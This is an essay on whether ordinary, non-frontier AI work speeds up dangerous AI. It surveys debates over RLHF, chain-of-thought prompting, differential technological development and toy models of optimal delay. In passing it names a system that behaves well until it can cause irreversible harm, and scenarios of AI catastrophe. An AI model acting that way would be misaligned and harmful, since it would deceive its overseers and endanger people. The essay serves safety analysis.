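# Does advancing AI capabilities in general, not only at the frontier, make AI less safe?

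## What the claim says and what it depends on

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, such as writing software, planning a chain of actions or finding a tumour on a scan. A model that could design a virus has that capability whether or not it does what people want. Safety means a low chance of serious harm, whether from people misusing a system or from a system pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Alignment research, a large part of safety work, tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The frontier is the set of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not.

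Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches a capable person at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed any person. People who fear that such systems will arrive before anyone can control them often want a pause or a slower pace at the frontier. Their view is the frontier claim, that pushing the most capable systems further raises risk. The general claim is that advancing AI capabilities anywhere in the field raises risk on balance. It covers non-frontier work, meaning work that improves or spreads AI without building the most capable systems, such as academic research, products and smaller models. It also covers some safety research. Someone can accept the frontier claim without the general one, for example if they think the next giant training run is reckless but see no harm in a university's paper on speech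 recognition.

### A request to stop, and whom it covers

Nate Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023) bluntly states the frontier claim. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social". He expected that building AGI before anyone understands it would kill all humans, and he asked everyone advancing the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. He did not ask for a permanent halt, because he thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, and he exempted alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as a regretted side effect.

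Readers asked how far the request extended. One, who wanted a job in AI safety but doubted that one would turn up, listed the alternatives: web development at OpenAI, infrastructure at Cohere (a strong developer but not a leading one), a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI, a job at a company that has no models of its own but whose product earns money for OpenAI, or non-AI engineering at Google. Another reader answered that building applications of existing AI was fine, but that nobody should do web development or infrastructure for a company that is advancing capabilities. Although that rule is easy to follow, it is hard to justify, because a web developer at OpenAI and a start-up that pays OpenAI for every query both help finance the next model, and the start-up may well contribute more.

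Soares clarified that he was asking people only to stop deliberately pushing the frontier themselves, not to avoid every action that might advance it. One reader objected that this request would apply to no one, since nobody reading the post would see themselves as the villain. But many people openly push the frontier and consider it a good thing, so the request does apply to them. His clarification includes no argument for the general claim, which requires an explanation of how work elsewhere speeds up the frontier or does harm without advancing it.

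### Five routes from ordinary work to higher risk

Leading developers can use methods published by a university group or small company in their next system. Products and investment bring those developers money and evidence of demand for more capable systems. People who learn to build AI on less capable models can later take their skills to a frontier company. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) counts the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. Cheap or downloadable models give more people access to existing capabilities, including some who are careless or malicious. And when rivals catch up with each other, each finds it harder to adopt safety measures that take time or reduce performance.

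Methods, money and trained people raise risk mainly by shortening timelines, meaning the time until AI reaches some dangerous or transformative level. Wider access can do harm even if timelines don't change. Michael Nielsen (2024) stresses this in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, where he argues that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of a doomsday cult, so he is most concerned with how much power a system confers. Competition can both speed up the leading developers and make them less careful at any given speed.

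Nobody can reliably predict from a project's purpose where its methods will be used. In the replies to Soares's request, one reader challenged the others to name a major advance that research into the inner workings of models had decisively influenced. Another reader suggested Hyena Hierarchy, a design for handling much longer texts, whose inventors cited work by the AI company Anthropic on circuits inside language models. A citation is weak evidence of decisive influence, and the reader who suggested the design added that it had yet to deliver what it promised. Researchers use the term capabilities externality for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of work done for another purpose, usually safety. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique from safety research that also made chatbots more useful.

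### What has to be true

If the harm comes from lost time, the general claim depends on three premises: that powerful AI may be catastrophic, that safety work takes time, and that the capabilities work in question shortens the time available for it.

Estimates of the danger run from negligible to nearly certain, with Soares near the top. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) collects more moderate figures. Two surveys of experts gave 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 18% for an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at 10%. Others reject the premise. Nielsen describes sceptics who think the scenarios sound like poor science fiction, and mentions the programmer John Carmack and many economists among the unpersuaded. He suspects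 that training explains much of the split, because physicists and chemists have a feel for how much hidden destructive potential matter has, and economists mostly do not. Nielsen takes the risk seriously but grants that it is reasonable to ask for a detailed scenario. However, any route to disaster that a person can already describe in detail does not need a superhuman mind to discover it.

The claim depends partly on whether safety research needs calendar time or mostly people and money. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, gives a toy case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the effort fails,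 even if the work that sped it up also completed all 900 of the parallel person-years. Soares was answering researchers who defend their work on the ground that it advances alignment more than capabilities. His argument here comes close to the general claim, because other benefits, however large, can't make up for having too little time to finish the slow pieces.

The whole example depends on the 25-year pieces. One reader replied that Soares had drawn his examples of slow work from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. The response was that alignment is still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. Other researchers think safety work depends more on access to the dangerous system itself than on years of preparation. Bostrom (2026) builds this view into his calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.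 He assumes moderate safety progress before AGI exists, very rapid progress for some weeks or months once researchers can examine the real system, and then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out. On those assumptions, it can be better to hurry towards AGI and pause just before deploying it. An early year is then worth less than a late one, so non-frontier work that uses up early years does less harm than the number of years lost would suggest.

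The claim also depends on whether a given piece of work changes AI timelines at all. A reader of Soares's note thought that the part of capabilities research that shortens timelines is almost entirely scaling, the building of ever larger models, and saw no reason why research on prompts or on interpreting models should matter much. Another observed that nearly every action has some effect on timelines, but that its effect on the attitudes of the people who will build AI is often much larger. Bostrom judged in 2017 that opening up existing research would hasten its use only a little, since so much was already public, and that a general rule of openness might even slow progress by removing the profits that pay for research. The effect also depends on who else would have done the work. If a rival would have published the same method three months later, publishing it now shortens timelines by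 three months at most. One reader asked why Soares's request would have any effect "given that China exists". If others would do the work anyway, any one person's contribution does less harm, but that doesn't make it beneficial.

Some people accept that AI could be catastrophic and that time would reduce the danger, but want it sooner anyway because people will die during the delay. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence might cure. His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left if it is never launched. He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the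 chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when x is below about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the bet near the threshold is a strange one, in which a 97% chance that everybody dies at once is offset in the average by a 3% chance that everybody gains an immensely long life. When Bostrom's later versions include people's reluctance to gamble their whole lives, longer waits come out best. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that any overall judgement would also depend on factors outside the paper, and said that he had put off an analysis of how to minimise existential risk and might never write it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), read the paper as an argument for accelerating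 AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of their disagreement is about whose lives count, which better forecasts of AI would not settle.

### Differential technological development

Few people who worry about AI want to slow technology in general. Many of them rely on the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term, though not the concept, to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002).

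Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanomachines could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore wanted them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that means speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slowing work on biological weapons. He considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it first and gains a lead.

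The principle's implications for AI depend on the estimates used, and Bostrom has reached different answers. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and an early arrival would help against other threats. By 2014 he leaned the other way. *Superintelligence 27: Pathways and enablers*, an online reading group's summary of his book *Superintelligence*, says that faster progress in computer hardware would probably be bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, let people build it with less understanding, and give small and less careful projects a better chance. In the 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom expected faster AI progress to do net good in the short and medium term and treated the long term as a separate, harder question.

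Someone who takes the principle seriously might also want to distinguish among capabilities rather than slow them all. One reader of Soares's note, for example, argued that a crucial period runs from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI until strong superintelligence arrives, and that each doubling of its length might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. On this view, keeping the systems in use close to what is technically possible could help lengthen the period. Another reader asked why such work would not bring forward the end of the period as much as its beginning, a question that anyone defending capabilities work on these grounds needs to answer.

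Sorting is difficult in practice. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. A more hopeful proposal, posted under Soares's request, is to measure a model's general abilities and its safety separately, before and after applying a technique, and see which changed. This can detect a direct gain in ability, but not money, trained staff, or an idea that somebody else picks up two years later. Much work will stay unsorted, and how one judges it depends on one's initial presumption. *Differential technological development: some early thinking*, a philanthropic funder's statement of its views, favours a default presumption that economic and technological development is good. People who hold the general claim presume the opposite about AI.

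### How long a delay is worth having

A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of nuclear war or a large asteroid strike does. Delaying superintelligence reduces the step risk but adds to the state risk. McAleese, who takes the distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He roughly estimated the state risk from natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year's delay reduces step risk by about 300 times as much as it adds to state risk.

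McAleese thought it would be a mistake for humanity to wait for centuries, even though those two figures alone would allow it, because engineered pandemics and other new technologies also bring step risks. Using Ord's estimates, he put these at about 8% in total this century, close to the 10% for AI, and an aligned superintelligence might help people through them. He also reasoned that if alignment research runs into diminishing returns, another year of it will at some point remove less risk than the extra year of waiting adds.

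An illustrative model shows how these pieces fit together. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to show the mechanism, and nobody should read the results as forecasts. If the transition to superintelligence comes after a delay of t years, let the total risk be

R(t) = A·exp(−t/τ) + s·t

Here A is the chance of catastrophe if the transition happened today. The time constant τ is the number of years that safety work needs to cut that chance to about 37% of its starting value, and s is the state risk that each year adds. One more year of waiting removes roughly (A/τ)·exp(−t/τ) of step risk and adds s. Total risk is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

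t = τ·ln(A/(sτ))

With A = 10%, τ = 10 years and s = 0.1% a year, the best delay is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 years. By then the step risk has fallen to 1% and the wait has added 2.3 percentage points, so the total risk is 3.3%, compared with 10% with no delay. If sτ is at least A, the best delay is zero. The next table keeps A at 10% and changes one other input at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Best delay | Total risk at that delay |
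|---|---|---|
| None (τ = 10 years, s = 0.1% a year) | 23 years | 3.3% |
| s = 0.003% a year, McAleese's figure | 58 years | 0.2% |
| s = 0.5% a year | 7 years | 8.5% |
| s = 1% a year | none | 10% |
| τ = 2 years (fast safety work) | 8 years | 1.0% |
| τ = 50 years (slow safety work) | 35 years | 8.5% |
| τ = 100 years (very slow safety work) | none | 10% |

A higher state risk shortens the delay quickly. One argument for a higher figure, in *Superintelligence 27*, starts from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. Something seems to stop nearly all civilisations from spreading through space. A hostile superintelligence would probably spread visibly too, so if the obstacle is still ahead of humanity, it is more likely to be some other danger that strikes before superintelligence arrives. The inference is shaky because the obstacle may be in our past, perhaps at the origin of life.

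The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. Bostrom found the same pattern in his more detailed calculations. If safety work in the starting case reduces risk for ten years and then reduces it no further, the best delay drops from 23 years to ten. The total risk at ten years is 4.7%, and each further year of delay adds 0.1% with no safety benefit.

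The argument that people will die because of delay amounts to choosing a different s. If s is an individual's yearly chance of dying, about 2.5% for someone with 40 years left, the best delay in the starting case is zero. With the same s and A raised to 50%, the best delay is about seven years, in line with the single-digit delays that Bostrom usually finds. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree by decades about the best delay if one counts threats to humanity and the other counts deaths.

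Binder (2021) analyzes a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should deploy once the AI risk is down to about 1%. But a government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does. If that risk is 1% a year, by the same reasoning the government would deploy once the AI risk is down to about 9%. Publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger, even if it had no effect on capabilities, by making a system safe enough for that government to deploy but still too risky for everyone else.

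The effect of a single piece of non-frontier work depends on how much the risk changes when superintelligence arrives slightly earlier. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five years in the starting case, bringing it forward by a year adds about half a percentage point of risk, and a week adds about 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand. If it would otherwise arrive in 30 years, which is later than the best delay of 23 years, a small speed-up slightly lowers total risk.

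A reader of Soares's request described a case of about this size. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had contributed to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, and the report may have inspired AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn GPT-4 into a self-directed agent. The reader guessed that this shortened the time left before the transition by no more than a few weeks, because other programmers were already building similar things, and thought the benefits of the testing were much larger. If the transition is five years away, losing three weeks would add about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The testing would have to lower that chance by more than this to reduce the risk overall.

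## Safety research that made models more useful: learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers who feared losing control of advanced AI developed it as alignment research, and OpenAI later used it in training ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Because of ChatGPT's commercial success, people dispute RLHF more than any other capabilities externality.

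### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers usually begin to correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. RLHF then adds three steps.

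The first is to collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer.

Next, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person will prefer A:

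P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a person prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to give the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. The finished reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read.

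Finally, the language model practises against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training tries to maximise the average of

r(answer) − β·log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without the second term, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

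### An alignment project that became a product

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains why he worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people rate an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system towards the actions they rated highly. The main alternative was to write down human values in formal terms. He expected simple versions of his approach to run into problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was able to do irreversible harm. But the more elaborate methods he hoped would help, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered this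 kind of learning impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

An early trial of RLHF on a language model in 2017 did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up seemed ready for use in products. Other colleagues continued the work, which led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

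*What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by a former OpenAI researcher, describes a second route from alignment research to ChatGPT. In 2021 John Schulman's team at OpenAI was working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Schulman gave alignment reasons for the project, roughly that a model able to look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. One member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and ChatGPT dropped the unreliable browsing.

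RLHF helped commercially because a company can't easily sell a model that ignores requests or insults customers. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. *What just happened?* treats the larger model as already having had supervised fine-tuning, which would make this a striking result for RLHF in particular, but OpenAI's announcement calls it only GPT-3. If it hadn't been fine-tuned, the comparison mostly shows how much any training on instructions helps, and doesn't settle how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning.

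### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano's defence mainly addresses that last point. He argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had cruder fixes for the obvious problems. He also argued that as the method became more valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it for commercial reasons. More generally, he expected the side effects of safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed up progress, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

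He also disliked delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He thought holding RLHF back would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that could later turn into a sudden jump in capabilities.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes that somebody else would soon have done the work. It argues that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not have occurred to the rest.

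The history of ChatGPT gives this some support. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive says that outside programmers had access to the underlying model for about ten months before the launch. He had expected one of them to build a chatbot, and OpenAI kept urging people to try, but "people wouldn't quite do it". However, one reader pointed out that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots, so programmers may have seen the opportunity but not been allowed to take it. Their failure to build a chat product on an existing model is also weak evidence about whether other companies would have missed RLHF.

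Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented under Christiano's post that he thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation. The comparisons he had seen between a model with supervised fine-tuning and its successor with RLHF showed a real but modest difference. He believed training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

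Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided an accidental, though poor, test of how much RLHF mattered. It apparently had supervised training without RLHF, and it behaved erratically enough for Habryka to call it economically unviable. But the account of its training was an outsider's guess, and another reader noticed that Bing repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests careless training. A third suggestion, which fits most of the evidence, is that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones. Preventing bad answers matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public. So RLHF probably mattered more to the product than Christiano allowed, even if commercial developers would have reached it eventually.

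The Conjecture researchers also worried that if every alignment researcher excused their work this way, the small accelerations would add up. If they simply add up, the problem is manageable, because anyone can estimate the whole group's effect. The problem is harder when the excuses depend on each other. Suppose two labs could each release the same kind of product, and each correctly believes that the other would do so within a month. Neither lab changes much by going ahead, but if both held back, the product might not appear for years.

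*What just happened?* suggests that something like this happened with ChatGPT. The rivals most likely to launch a chatbot also employed researchers who cared about alignment and justified their own work by pointing at others, which it calls a "colossal coordination failure". Habryka similarly thought a forceful argument about commercial effects might have dissuaded Schulman. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. The excuse is sound when competitors would ignore any appeal to stop, but much weaker when they are colleagues who might listen.

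### Whether small gains compound

The Conjecture reply also argues that a small early increase in capability can bring catastrophe much closer, because progress looks exponential for long stretches. It illustrates this with a graph of capability rising towards a level at which AI becomes lethal.

The simplest version of this argument is wrong. Let C be capability, and suppose that its speed of growth depends only on its current level, so that dC/dt = kC. If capability doubles every D months, a one-off gain of a fraction g brings every later threshold forward by

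D × log₂(1 + g)

If capability doubles every eight months, a 10% gain brings later progress forward by 8 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.1 months. A threshold four doublings away is reached after 30.9 months instead of 32, and one ten doublings away after 78.9 months instead of 80. The difference stays at 1.1 months even though the absolute gap in capability grows as the 10% applies to a larger number.

This is true whether or not growth is exponential, as long as the field's speed depends only on its current capability. The gain moves the field to a point it would have reached a little later, and from there the field follows the same path. One reader wondered whether the argument might work if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises with capability. A 10% gain would then save more time early on, when the field is moving slowly, but still no more than the field would have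 needed to make that gain itself.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this objection in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He observed that the supposedly small increase on the graph was worth a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. If growth is exponential, he wrote, it is enough to estimate how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress. The authors replied that the graph was only an illustration, meant to show how hard it is to recognise a large effect while it still looks small. They gave the example of a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which then compounds at 20% a year.

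After ten years that $2 billion has grown to $12.4 billion, but if total investment started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate, it has reached $619 billion. At both dates, the extra money adds 2% to what investment would otherwise have been and puts it about 1.3 months ahead of schedule. Shah asked why the authors were measuring value in dollars when their graph had shown capability. They thought more equations would be a poor use of their time, since nobody understands AI progress well enough to model it properly.

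The argument that others would have done the work looks stronger under the same model. If another lab would have found the same 10% improvement a year later, capability from that date on is the same with or without the early discovery. The early discovery affects only thresholds reached during that year, unless the other lab's researchers use the time they save to find something else.

A larger effect needs a second variable, such as investment that responds to results. Suppose a threshold is 60 months away, and the 10% gain attracts enough money to make growth 5% faster from then on. The threshold arrives 3.9 months early, 1.1 months because of the gain itself and 2.8 because of the faster growth. The faster growth makes a bigger difference the further away the threshold is, so its effect compounds. If the same money would have arrived a year later anyway, the faster growth brings the threshold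 forward by only about 0.6 months. The Conjecture researchers' conclusion could still be right, but it depends on how strongly results attract money, staff and competitors, which their exponential curve leaves out.

### How much safety work speeds up the field

Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He guessed that his work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

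The estimates for ChatGPT are larger. After some argument about how much investment it had attracted, Christiano guessed that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated that it had shortened timelines by eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. In the illustrative model used earlier, with superintelligence otherwise five years away, Christiano's range adds 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and Habryka's full range adds 0.08 to 0.16. Both also expected effects beyond lost time, and Habryka worried most about the number of companies now racing each other.

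The most useful estimates of how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI progress are Christiano's, in the discussion under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Another participant there credited him with the early work on human feedback. He imagined a field in which 10% of researchers work on safety without worrying about side effects on capabilities, and he expected those researchers to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%.

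The second figure is much smaller than 10% because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and tend to start after others have taken the easiest ideas. They also need chips for their experiments, and hiring more people does not produce more chips. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power, then a 3% gain from 10% more people implies a power of about 0.3. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed progress by only about 24%. Safety researchers should each speed progress less because they are working on something else.

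A 1% speed-up over five years saves 18 days, which adds about 0.025 percentage points of risk (1 in 4,000) in the illustrative model. A tenth of the field working on safety would have to reduce risk by more than that to be worthwhile, and it would be surprising if so much safety work achieved less. On these numbers, the claim that advancing capabilities in general makes AI less safe fails by a wide margin for ordinary safety research.

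The numbers are a rough guess about the average, though, as Christiano said, and a few results may account for most of the effect. Another participant in the thread argued that some of the most valuable ideas in AI, such as RLHF, come from people worried about safety. Christiano replied that the field already had plenty of clever ideas and kept making the mistake of preferring them to spending money on larger models. He thought any acceleration of AI by people who care about safety had come almost entirely from correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

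He did not count GPT-3 as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved knew they were making a large advance in capabilities. But its supporters defended it partly on safety grounds. *What just happened?* recounts how Dario Amodei, who led the work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, argued that alignment research needed stronger language models. Counting everything done in the name of safety gives a much higher total than 1%. The 1% figure is right for a researcher deciding whether to study honesty or robustness, but it is too low for judging the overall effect of the people who call themselves the safety community.

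The benefits of RLHF are uncertain too. Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile, because it fixed basic problems and let researchers move on to harder ones. But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate to become interesting on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. He thought the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches better suited to small models.

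### Measuring safety and capability separately

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) develop in more detail the idea of measuring safety and general capability separately, which also comes up under Soares's request. For example, researchers might measure safety by a model's resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and capability by its accuracy at recognising ordinary images. If both rise together, the method may have improved safety only as much as a general gain in capability would have. The aim is to improve safety relative to general capability, preferably while leaving capability unchanged.

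By this standard, they regard human feedback as suspect. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model to satisfy people across many tasks can amount to making it smarter. They suggest modelling lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Accuracy is a general capability, so they recommend that safety researchers work on the other two.

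In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) later checked whether common safety tests measure anything distinct from capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests and used a statistical technique to find the single score that best captured the differences between the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. Two tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary of the study, reports high correlations for around half of the safety tests they examined.

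These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they don't show that alignment research raises capability. Newer models tend to have had more computation and more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. The study does show that a company could improve its score on a popular alignment test just by building a larger model. As Christiano argued in the thread on Altman's interview, the risk of losing control depends on how safe systems are once they have a given level of capability, so reaching that level sooner doesn't reduce it.

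Christiano still thought it a mistake to judge research by its ratio of safety to capability. He considered a project that yields ten units of safety and one of capability better than one that yields one unit of safety and no capability, but the second has the higher ratio. He preferred to take the gain in safety and subtract X times the acceleration of timelines, where X is the harm of one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. If each unit of capability brings one unit of acceleration, the first project is better whenever X is less than nine.

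A participant who defended Hendrycks's approach accepted that the balance of benefits is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers should still aim for minimal side effects. People under commercial pressure are good at persuading themselves that the safety benefits of their work outweigh the harm from advancing capabilities. The history of RLHF makes that a reasonable fear, but a strict rule against side effects would also exclude much of the safety work most likely to be used. Christiano pointed out that unreliable models and models that confidently state falsehoods are both hard to sell, so any real progress on robustness or honesty makes AI more valuable. His opponent agreed that safety makes AI easier to sell, but considered the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

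## A prompting trick that led to reasoning models

RLHF took a team at a leading company several years to develop. Chain-of-thought prompting, getting a language model to write out its working before it answers, took almost no resources to discover, and some of the people who first noticed it were playing a game at the time. The idea now underlies reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. This is the strongest case for the view that people outside the leading labs can advance the frontier with few resources.

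### What the players found

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model improvises the story. In July 2020, players could use a version that ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication wrong when users asked for the answer outright. Players and other early users found they could get the right answer by inventing a character who solved the problem step by step in conversation. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, dates this discovery to July 2020.

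Branwen thinks the trick works because GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text in front of it, so written steps act as scratch paper. Splitting a problem into easier steps also helps by making each step more reliable. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ, so on a five-step problem, 90% reliability per step gives a 59% chance of a correct answer, and 99% gives 95%. Branwen reckons that getting the same improvement just by making the model bigger might take more than ten times the scale.

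Researchers soon measured the effect. In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and compared models trained to write full solutions with models trained to give only the answer. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any extra training. That May, Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step".

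| Study | Model | Test | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | GSM8K | 5.2% | 20.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues | InstructGPT, large version | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | InstructGPT, large version | MultiArith (easier sums) | 17.7% | 78.7% |

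The prompt worked only on a large model. *Chain of thought reasoning*, a post about the Google work on the company's developer forum, puts the minimum size at about 100 billion parameters. No hobbyist could have trained such a model in 2020. The discovery cost little because OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-3 and a game company rented out access to it.

It is harder to show that the players influenced the later papers. Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues, who had trained a model to explain its solutions to algebra problems. Kojima and colleagues have a real but slight connection to the enthusiasts, because they tested a similar prompt from a 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who had cited Branwen's writing on GPT-3.

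The Conjecture researchers credit the players with more influence in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, saying that a small circle around AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread and that this delay "drastically slowed down progress". The delay was only 18 months, from July 2020 to January 2022, and Shah asked why anyone should think the slowdown was drastic. Another reader argued that writing out the steps is just what people try when they want a model to do maths, that the labs had discussed it many times, and that it caught on once models were good enough to benefit. The dates of the papers support this reader's account, since several groups reached the idea within two years. The players themselves probably had almost no effect on timelines, but they did show that a discovery this important could be made outside a laboratory.

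### From a prompt to a training method

Also in 2022, Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google used the idea to train a model on its own reasoning. Their method, STaR, has the model write out its reasoning for many questions, trains it on the reasoning that ended in correct answers, and repeats the process. They used GPT-J, a free six-billion-parameter model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. It scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 60% when trained to give only answers. So outsiders could contribute to this second stage too, using a much smaller model than the prompt needed to work on its own.

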